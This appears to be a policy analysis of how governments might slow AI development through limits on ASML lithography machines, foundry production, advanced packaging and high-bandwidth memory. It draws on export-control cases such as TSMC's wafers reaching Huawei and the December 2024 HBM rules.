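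Building and testing an EUV machine recently took about 22 weeks. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less and by using research space for production. Delivery still takes more than a year from the order, and in July ASML was close to fully booked for 2027. Chipmakers that saw a ban coming therefore couldn't stockpile many machines. At 65 machines a year, ASML has somewhere between 20 and 27 unfinished machines in its clean rooms at any time, and a government would have to decide what to do with them.

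### Stopping sales

If ASML stopped selling machines, chip output would probably still be rising a year later because of machines already delivered. Those shipped just before the stop would take months to install and adjust, and ASML says turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

If ASML stopped selling machines, the number of machines would stop growing but wouldn't shrink. ASML says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If sales stopped at the end of 2026, chipmakers would have about 375 EUV machines at the end of 2028 instead of 570, about a third fewer. The shortfall in capacity would be somewhat larger, because new machines are faster than old ones.

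Chipmakers could partly make up for this by upgrading the machines they had. ASML rates its current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers per hour, against 160 for the previous one. In 2025 it upgraded so many early 3800Es to full speed in customers' factories that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from new machines to service. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025. They brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes upgrade sales as higher than expected.

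A sales ban that allowed upgrades would therefore still let capacity grow substantially. Making 375 machines 20% faster on average would add as much capacity as 75 new ones, which is more than ASML planned to make in all of 2026. But Nordqvist points out that faster lithography raises output only if the rest of the factory keeps pace, and Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* similarly notes that running machines for more hours raises output only up to a point.

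The biggest weakness of a sales stop is that AI processors use only a small share of the world's advanced wafers, so chipmakers could make more of them without any new machines. By a rough calculation, one EUV machine could print the processors for more than 2 million AI chips a year. A machine rated at 220 wafers per hour and running 80% of the time would make about 1.5 million exposures a year. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine roughly 20 times, so one machine could handle about 75,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies, enough for about 30 of Nvidia's flagship chips, which use two each.

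Real factories produce much less per machine, because fine patterns need longer exposures, older machines are slower and some dies don't work. But even at a third of that rate, about 35 machines could print the processors for the 26 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. That is less than a tenth of the EUV machines ASML will have delivered by the end of 2026. Most of the others print memory chips or processors for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

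If machine sales stopped, foundries would have to choose which customers to supply, and AI companies would probably outbid the makers of phones and laptops. AI chip output could then double or more while consumer electronics became scarcer and more expensive. The switch would take time because foundries have contracts with their other customers, may use a different manufacturing process for phone processors than for AI chips, and would need more packaging capacity. Still, supporters of a pause would be asking the public to accept higher phone prices for a measure that might not slow AI for years.

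### How memory makers change the picture

Memory makers also buy EUV machines, and demand from AI is growing fastest in their part of the market. ASML reports that all three major makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, are benefiting from AI, and that DRAM makers adopted more EUV in 2025 as it became cheaper per exposure. According to AllMind's transcript *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*, memory accounted for 30% of ASML's system sales that quarter. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML expects system sales to grow by 75% for memory makers in 2026 and by 25% for makers of advanced processors. These sales figures include DUV machines as well as EUV.

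A flagship AI chip might carry eight HBM stacks with twelve DRAM dies each, or 96 in all. About 500 of these dies fit on a wafer, so each AI chip takes up about a fifth of a memory wafer but only about a thirtieth of a processor wafer. If the memory wafer gets five EUV exposures and the processor wafer gets 20, each AI chip needs about one wafer exposure for its memory and two-thirds of one for its processor. Counting memory would then more than double AI's use of EUV machines, to perhaps a fifth of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since many AI chips carry less memory and Micron made the DRAM for one recent generation of HBM without any EUV.

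A fifth would still leave plenty of EUV capacity to divert, but most of it would be in factories that don't make memory. SK Hynix can't easily use a machine that TSMC has installed in Taiwan. Memory makers would have to divert capacity from their own ordinary DRAM, and The Next Web reports that the AI memory shortage is already raising the prices of consumer electronics. A sales stop would therefore probably limit the supply of HBM before that of AI processors.

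Memory makers could avoid some of the effect of a ban on EUV machines by printing more layers with DUV, at higher cost. Extending the ban to DUV machines would prevent this, but it would be much harder to justify because chipmakers use DUV for everything from car parts to sensors. ASML expects to make about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that capacity by 30%.

### Stopping parts and service

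A service stop would affect the machines chipmakers already have, which a sales stop would not. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, including engineers who keep the machines running around the clock. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes an engineer in Arizona who plans scheduled maintenance and handles faults that the first-line team can't fix. Support teams resolve about 95% of problems locally and pass the rest to a regional network. These local teams work for ASML, so the 95% figure doesn't show how long a chipmaker could keep its machines running without ASML's help.

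EUV machines also use up parts. The mirror that collects light from the tin plasma loses reflectivity as it gets dirty, so technicians have to clean or replace it periodically. Droplet generators wear out too. A chipmaker with no new parts could keep printing for a while, but its machines would slow down and then begin to stop.

Even with full support, new models are often unavailable. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that high-NA machines were available 84% of the time in July, and that ASML aimed for 90% by the fourth quarter. Low-NA machines have had years longer to mature, and chipmakers use them for nearly all current EUV production, so the high-NA figure overstates how fragile the whole fleet is.

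No chipmaker is known to have lost ASML's service for its EUV machines, so nobody has measured how fast output would fall. The closest cases come from China and involve older technology. After new US export rules in October 2022, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from Yangtze Memory Technologies, which makes flash memory. The company cut staff but kept producing chips, and later expanded with more Chinese equipment. Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM startup, lost its American suppliers in 2018 before reaching volume production, and its plans stalled. An experienced chipmaker can evidently keep machines running without the manufacturer's help for some time, at least when other companies make similar equipment.

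EUV machines would probably be harder to keep running without ASML. There is no second manufacturer to provide parts, and a Zeiss mirror is harder to copy than a pump. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that his factories depended on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis, and that an invader couldn't operate them. Liu had an interest in deterring an invasion, so he may have overstated this somewhat. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

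Chip production would most likely decline over months rather than stop suddenly. TSMC could strip parts from some machines to keep others running, hire ASML's local engineers, and reserve its remaining parts for the machines that make its most profitable products, including AI chips. If governments announced the ban in advance, TSMC could also stock up on parts, although ASML needs many of the same parts for new machines. Because a foundry could favor AI customers as its capacity shrank, total chip output would probably fall well before AI chip output did. A short service ban might therefore mostly affect chips for phones and PCs.

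Continued support can keep lithography machines working for decades. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, still work, and ASML has spent about a decade redesigning their electronics and finding replacement parts to keep them running until at least 2035. A service ban that included these machines and newer DUV models would reach far beyond AI. ASML estimates that about two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones are made on PAS 5500 machines. A ban limited to EUV would spare most makers of simpler chips but still affect every product that uses leading-edge processors.

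The forum proposal to service only compliant foundries would use this dependence selectively. It has an advantage over a sales stop, because a foundry that gave in could get ASML's engineers and parts back within days, whereas a new machine takes more than a year to arrive. But ASML couldn't withhold service only for AI chips, because the same lithography machine can print both AI chips and phone chips. It would have to withhold service from the whole foundry until the foundry agreed to stop making AI chips. Congress is considering a related measure, the MATCH Act, which would ban servicing advanced machines at Chinese chipmakers, but nobody in government is proposing one for TSMC.

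### Shutting machines down remotely

PauseAI's claim that a pause button already exists rests on reports that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely. Bloomberg published the main report in May 2024. American officials had asked Dutch and Taiwanese officials what would happen to the machines if China attacked Taiwan. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

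The evidence for a kill switch is fairly good but secondhand. No public document explains how it works, whether TSMC could block it or whether ASML has ever tested it on a production machine. Its reported purpose was to keep an invader from using the machines, and TSMC would have strong reasons to cooperate then.

ASML has been more open about monitoring. In 2026 it denied an American allegation that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Tech Policy Press reports that the company said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, the data that machines send back to ASML. Inspectors enforcing a production limit could use this data to check how many machines were running and where, without entering a factory. But ASML would have to agree to share the data, and receiving data from a machine doesn't establish that the company can turn the machine off.

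If the kill switch works, a shutdown would stop EUV printing within hours. Factories would keep producing AI chips for weeks or even a few months, because wafers past their last EUV step could still be finished and packaged. Wafers that still needed EUV would be stuck partway through, and many would probably spoil, because some steps have to follow each other quickly. Production of phone, PC and memory chips would stop along with that of AI chips. Telemetry might let ASML shut down only a chosen number of machines, but the foundry would still decide what to print on the rest.

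TSMC wants its machines to be useless to an invader, but it doesn't want them disabled while it is making chips for its customers. If it thought the Dutch government might order ASML to shut them down remotely to slow AI, it could try to cut the machines off from outside networks, and Samsung, Intel and the memory makers could do the same. They would lose ASML's remote diagnosis, but they might accept slower repairs to avoid a shutdown. Governments could probably surprise chipmakers this way only once, and if they announced the plan, chipmakers might disconnect their machines before it was used.

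## Foundries and packaging: refusing to make AI chips

ASML can't withhold its machines from AI chips alone, but a foundry chooses which chips it makes. TSMC could refuse AI orders and keep making processors for phones, laptops and cars. It already turns away some Chinese orders to comply with American export rules. A government could also limit advanced packaging, which is used mostly for AI chips, instead of wafer production. Either measure would hurt ordinary chip buyers much less than a lithography ban, but someone would have to distinguish AI chips from other chips.

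### How a foundry would stop making one kind of chip

Every chip design has its own set of photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A leading-edge factory runs wafers for many customers through the same machines, and its software tracks which masks and settings each batch needs. To stop making an Nvidia chip, TSMC would start no more wafers with that chip's masks and offer the machine time to another customer whose chips use the same process, so the machines could keep running.

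After a refusal, AI chips would keep reaching buyers for several months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates assumes that a foundry finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Making the wafer takes roughly three months, so refusing to start new AI wafers would take about five months to reduce sales. Refusing to package AI chips would take about two. Designers could also sell some chips from stock. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, valued at manufacturing cost, though not all of that was AI chips.

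Stopping packaging would take effect sooner than stopping fabrication, but it would be easier to undo. If foundries kept making AI processors, designers could store the dies and have them packaged as soon as the limit ended or another firm offered to do the work. A limit meant to last would probably have to cover both steps.

### What identifies an AI chip

Four physical features separate most AI chips from most other chips, and each has exceptions.

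| Feature | Typical AI chip | Other chips that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, 208 billion in its later B200 | Gaming GPUs, large laptop and server processors |
| Die size | 814 mm² for the H100, against roughly 100 mm² for a phone processor | Gaming GPUs, some server processors |
| Memory interface | Connections for HBM stacks | Some networking and scientific computing chips |
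| Packaging | CoWoS or something similar | Some networking and programmable chips |

A test based on size alone would catch too many chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has 76 billion transistors, almost as many as the H100, but it uses ordinary graphics memory. HBM is probably the best single test, because few products other than AI chips justify its price. It would miss some AI chips, though, such as the wafer-sized processor made by the American company Cerebras, which needs no HBM because its memory is on the silicon itself. A sensible definition would cover chips that use HBM and also very large processors with a lot of on-chip memory.

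Regulators also use measures of performance. The law firm Pillsbury describes a January 2026 rule that lets American officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. These measures are closer to what matters for AI than transistor counts are, but a foundry can't determine them by inspecting a wafer, so it would have to rely on the designer or test the finished chip.

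### The TSMC wafers that ended up with Huawei

The United States has restricted Huawei's access to TSMC since 2020. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's latest AI chip. Huawei replied that it hadn't produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

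TSMC had made the wafers, worth roughly $500 million, in 2023 and 2024 for another customer, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's account of a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, describes Sophgo as a front company for Huawei and puts the number of dies in the millions. Sophgo has denied having any business relationship with Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives more than 2 million chips, which fits the value of the wafers. At about $10,000 each, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each wafer has room for about 80 of Huawei's large dies. If half the dies worked, Huawei would have received 2 million.

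Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips, more than the 800,000 that You and colleagues estimate Huawei produced in all of 2025.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. The US Commerce Department then sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping AI chips made with 7 nm or finer processes to Chinese customers from November 11, 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). TelecomLead's *America asks Taiwan’s TSMC to halt supply of AI chips to China* notes that a letter let officials act without a long rulemaking. TSMC could face a penalty of about $1 billion.

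The case is a serious warning about enforcing a pause through conditional limits, such as the forum proposal under which foundries would serve only compliant AI companies. TSMC had strong reasons to avoid this embarrassment, but an outside laboratory had to discover where the dies had gone. The case is weaker evidence against a limit on all AI chips. TSMC couldn't see who would end up with a chip. Under a general limit, it would only need to know what kind of chip it was making, and large dies built for AI are hard to mistake for phone processors.

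### The American due-diligence rule for foundries

The main regulatory response, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), shows how a government could define AI chips for a foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it in January 2025. Lawyers call it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

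The rule starts from a presumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip (a processor rather than a memory chip) with a 16/14 nm process or anything finer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data center chip. The foundry then needs a license to export it, unless it can overcome the presumption. In the 2025 version it could do so in three ways:

- The designer was on a list of approved companies, or was an "authorized" designer based in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, whose sales the foundry reported to BIS every quarter.
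- The foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a separate approved list made the same attestation.

Chips without HBM get a higher limit, which rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

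BIS has foundries estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can produce. At 138 million per square millimeter, a common estimate for TSMC's 5 nm process, a die reaches 30 billion at about 217 mm². An iPhone processor is about half that size, and an H100 is nearly four times as large. BIS based its tests on process and transistor count because a foundry knows which process it used and can learn the final count from whoever packages the chip. It also noted that contracts may forbid foundries from analyzing a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from those files.

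A production limit could reuse the technical tests but not the exemptions. BIS's original list of 33 approved designers includes the companies that a pause would most need to stop, such as Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Cerebras.

### The rule's status in late 2026

For more than a year it was unclear how much of the rule applied. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden administration rule containing the worldwide license requirement that the foundry rule relied on. BIS still treated the foundry rule as in effect in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to the end of the year. In the letter the House Select Committee on China published in August, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm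 that the foundry rule remained in effect. He wrote that many companies seemed to be following it, but that others could use the ambiguity as cover.

BIS settled the matter with a new rule, in force since November 19, that narrows the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the new rule sharply cuts back the route through approved packaging companies, and that South Korea's chip industry worries about the effect on Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms.

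TSMC almost immediately halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets an American license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process two years after the Huawei discovery. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC must also look more closely at customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. Samsung suspended some shipments too.

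The speed of TSMC's response suggests that a foundry can stop a whole category of orders within days if its government or a powerful foreign one insists. But the tests also catch unrelated products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that 16 nm and 14 nm processes are a decade old and that the new controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. BIS can accept this because the harm falls mainly on Chinese customers. A worldwide production limit would need narrower tests, most obviously ones based on HBM and advanced packaging.

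### AI's share of wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the processor dies made with the 3 nm to 5 nm processes that current AI chips use.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of each component and how much of it the four companies' chips would have needed. For processor wafers, it divided TSMC's reported revenue by an estimated price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' estimates for the end of each year and filled in the months between. For HBM, it started from Micron's estimate that the market was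 worth $35 billion in 2025. To estimate demand, it multiplied estimated chip sales by the silicon, packaging and memory in each chip, allowed for defects and inventories, and shifted the totals back in time to when each component was used.

Updated estimates published in May 2026 are similar but more detailed. The four companies used about 11% of leading-edge wafers in both 2024 and 2025. They took nearly all of the CoWoS supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and 80–85% after TSMC expanded it. Epoch AI reports that by the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all the HBM, partly because American export controls had closed off the Chinese market.

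The wafer figure seems fairly reliable. Epoch AI first assumed that foundries made the dies 16 weeks before the chips shipped and later changed this to ten weeks, but the result moved by only about one percentage point. The research firm SemiAnalysis also made its own count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, and Epoch AI's numbers are 4% to 13% higher. The packaging figure is less certain because it depends on analysts' guesses about capacity. All the figures leave out smaller AI chip programs, such as Microsoft's and Meta's, so AI's full share is somewhat higher.

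If AI companies outbid other buyers, as they probably would after a stop on ASML's sales, a cap on advanced wafers wouldn't reduce AI chip output until it had removed the 88% of wafers that go to other products. Halving AI chip output would take a 94% cut. If the government capped CoWoS instead, and AI used 85% of it, a cut of about 58% would halve AI chip output. Other CoWoS customers would lose their supply, but they buy only 15% of a specialized service that most phones, cars and household devices don't need. Real markets wouldn't be this extreme, but the difference is large enough to remain even if the estimates are far off. The same reasoning applies to HBM.

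If a foundry refused AI orders directly, other customers might benefit, because about a ninth of the world's most advanced wafers would become available to them.

The gap between AI's share of advanced wafers and its share of advanced packaging will probably narrow. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers over the next few years. A wafer cap would then affect AI sooner than it would today, though other buyers would still lose a great deal first.

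### What a refusal would cost TSMC

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of the company's 2025 revenue. Total revenue was about $122 billion, so AI accelerators brought in roughly $22 billion. This figure includes processors for AI data centers and the control chips inside HBM stacks.

TSMC wouldn't lose all of that. The four designers' 11% share comes to about 420,000 wafers in 2025, worth perhaps $8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. TSMC could sell much of that capacity to makers of phones, PCs and servers, though it might have to lower its prices. The packaging lines would be harder to fill with other work, because hardly anyone else needs them at that scale.

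Lost growth would hurt TSMC more. Wei also forecast that AI revenue would grow by more than 50% a year through 2029, which would bring it above $100 billion. TSMC is building factories on that expectation, and a limit would leave it with too few customers for its expensive plants. American export rules have never imposed a comparable loss. When TSMC began holding back some Chinese 16 nm orders in early 2025, Wccftech's *TSMC To Restrict Orders Below 16nm From China* reported that all 16 nm orders made up less than 10% of TSMC's revenue, and Chinese designers placed only some of them.

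### Who could take over

Because AI chips use a small share of wafers, refusing to make them would have little effect on other customers, but a substitute foundry would also need relatively little capacity to replace them. If TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, its rivals, mainly Samsung and Intel, had capacity for about 380,000 wafers in 2025, almost as many as the four AI designers used. On paper, they could have replaced most of TSMC's AI wafers by dropping their other work.

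In practice, switching foundries would take years. Each foundry has its own design rules, so Nvidia couldn't send its TSMC design to Samsung unchanged. It would have to redo much of the physical design, make new masks and work through early defects. CSIS reports that major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years from concept through validation, and that designing a leading AI chip at 5 nm costs more than $500 million. With enough money and urgency, designers might move somewhat faster, but their first chips would probably be worse and more expensive. Samsung has a head start with at least one customer, since Tesla agreed in 2025 to have it make a future AI chip.

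Packaging suppliers such as ASE, Amkor and Intel could step in sooner. TSMC went from about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and analysts expect around 100,000 by the end of 2026. If governments limited only TSMC's packaging, other firms could probably replace much of it within a year or two, using processors that TSMC still made. A packaging limit would therefore have to cover every company that can join HBM to a large processor. But if TSMC refused to make the processors, these firms would have little to package.

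If the whole company refused AI orders, TSMC's Arizona plants would stop making AI chips too. But if Taiwan ordered a limit and the United States opposed it, those plants might keep making them. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which is more than half of what the four designers used in 2025. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC announced the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. However, TSMC has had to send AI wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but doesn't expect production until 2028. Until American packaging catches up, Taiwan could hold up most AI chips made in Arizona.

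Chinese customers that TSMC turns away can turn to SMIC instead. DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* described this possibility after TSMC suspended shipments in early 2025. SMIC could not replace TSMC as a supplier to Nvidia or Google at current volumes.

### What inspectors could check at a factory

If governments agreed on a limit, each would want proof that the others' foundries were keeping to it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the technical measures a halt might need and grades how ready each one is. A high grade means no technological hurdle remains, a medium grade means real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade means not even a working prototype exists.

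Shutting a factory down gets a high grade because other countries could confirm it from satellite images and electricity use, without entering the building. Detecting the construction of new factories also gets a high grade, since advanced plants are huge and there are only dozens of them. Barnett and colleagues rely on this in one of their plans, a moratorium on new AI chips, and argue that rival states could easily verify that nobody was making cutting-edge chips.

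That argument works best if the factories close. A factory that has stopped making AI chips but still makes phone processors looks the same from space as it did before and uses about as much power. Inspectors would have to go inside to check what it makes, and Barnett and colleagues give only a medium grade to on-site inspections that check output limits or authorized designs.

To check a foundry's output, inspectors would count wafers as they enter and leave, and compare the totals with the foundry's purchases of blank wafers. To enforce a cap on chips, they would also need the results of the tests that foundries run on each die, because the share of dies that work varies between products and improves over time.

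To check designs, inspectors could keep a register of approved mask sets and compare it with the masks in use. They could also pick finished dies at random and examine them within weeks of production. TechInsights examined Huawei's chip in a similar way, but only after the product had gone on sale. Foundries would resist, since their customers compete with each other and guard their designs closely. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by recording only die size and whether the chip has HBM connections, and asking for more detail when a die looks suspicious.

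A narrow limit on AI chips may be easiest to apply and check at packaging plants. TSMC does its advanced packaging in separate plants from its wafer factories, and most of its CoWoS packaging is for AI chips. Closing CoWoS lines would affect few other products and would be easier to confirm than a change in what a wafer factory prints. Inspectors would still have to visit, because some of these plants also package phone processors.

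Barnett and colleagues give a low grade to checking that new chips contain working hardware controls on their use. PauseAI's plan to continue production and license large-scale use would depend on these controls. For now, inspectors would find it much easier to confirm that a factory has stopped making AI chips than to confirm that the controls on its chips will enforce a license.

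## High-bandwidth memory: limits on three suppliers

Governments could also act a step before packaging, by limiting the memory that goes into AI chips. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and AI chips use over 90% of it, so a limit would directly affect very few other products. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, which provides some evidence on how a limit would work.

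### How HBM works

Ordinary DRAM chips connect to the processor through a circuit board, over relatively few wires. To make HBM, manufacturers create tiny vertical holes through DRAM dies, fill them with metal, and stack the dies so that these connections, called through-silicon vias, line up. A logic die at the bottom manages traffic between the stack and the processor. A stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM dies, and one bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack, which is one reason HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM.

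The stack connects to the processor through the interposer. *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair, describes HBM's interface as 16 times wider than that of standard memory. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits per stack. At 11 billion bits per second on each connection, one HBM4 stack can deliver about 2.8 terabytes (TB) of data per second. Eight stacks would deliver about 22 TB per second, which matches Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

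SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, after working on it with AMD. HBM first appeared in a gaming graphics card, but *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, now uses it. According to the paper, AI chips often sit idle while they wait for data, so a faster processor doesn't help much if its memory can't keep up.

### Why memory speed limits large models

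A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from memory into the processor. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this.

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 8 TB per second, and its processor can do up to 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Suppose it runs a model that uses 200 billion weights for each token, stored as 4-bit numbers that take up 100 GB. Loading the weights once takes 12.5 milliseconds. The calculation needs about two operations per weight, or 400 billion, which the processor can do in about 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. That user could get at most 80 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast processor.

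Operators leave less of the processor idle by serving many users together, since the users can all share one load of the weights. In this example, about 400 users would keep the processor busy. But the chip also stores a record of each conversation and must load it for every token, so memory becomes the limit again when conversations are long. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens both the loading and the calculation.

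Memory bandwidth matters less when a model processes a prompt than when it writes an answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's words together and so does much more calculation for each byte it loads. Ordinary training also depends less on bandwidth, because the model processes long passages of existing text in a similar way. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Writing those answers requires high bandwidth, just as running a chatbot does.

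### The three suppliers and the shortage

A limit that singled out the market leader in HBM could be out of date within a year. SK Hynix's lead over Samsung in HBM revenue shrank from 49 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 to 17 a year later, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung expects HBM4 to help it catch up (Jie 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). SK Hynix, which built its lead as a key supplier to Nvidia, had trouble getting its HBM4 approved by customers, and 권 cites a UBS forecast that Samsung will ship slightly more HBM than SK Hynix in 2027, with 41% of shipments against 39%.

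SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 major customers, under agreements that typically last five years. Memory makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by August, according to Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

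SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, and the first phase of its Yongin site will start full-scale operation in 2027. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity this year, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. CSIS doubts that the company's new plants will ease shortages before late 2027 (*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*). A limit imposed soon, before this capacity opens, could keep some of it from being used for HBM.

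HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at around 13% to 14%. It estimated the cost of each component in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, then multiplied by the number of chips produced. If the errors in the cost estimates all skewed memory's share in the same direction, its late-2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%, so it is very likely more than half.

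Memory's share may have dipped in mid-2026. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026 while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, though Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027. SK Hynix switched some HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM while its HBM4 was delayed. That had changed by the end of the year. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports TrendForce's forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices will rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM but 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM, so HBM is now pulling the average up.

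### The American controls of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply with its HBM controls. BIS justified the controls by saying that advanced AI models need the memory capacity and bandwidth HBM provides. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Nearly all HBM from the second generation onward exceeds this threshold.

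The rule covers stacks made outside the United States because it uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. This let the United States restrict what Samsung and SK Hynix sold to China from South Korea.

The US government had been signaling the controls for nine months, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or two years of production at the 2025 rate. Epoch AI found a matching jump in its own data. The share of world HBM supply not used by the four big American designers rose to about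 38% in the last quarter of 2024.

Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. The rule covered loose stacks but not memory attached to a chip, so several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in a way that made it easy to remove there. Patel and colleagues think this trade stopped after they exposed it, but they don't rule out other smuggling.

Huawei's output kept rising despite the controls. Patel and colleagues had predicted it would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because Chinese-made memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now estimates Huawei will make 1.5 million. About half of these will use slower memory that isn't standard HBM. Another 430,000 will use the last of the Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 will use other smuggled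 stacks.

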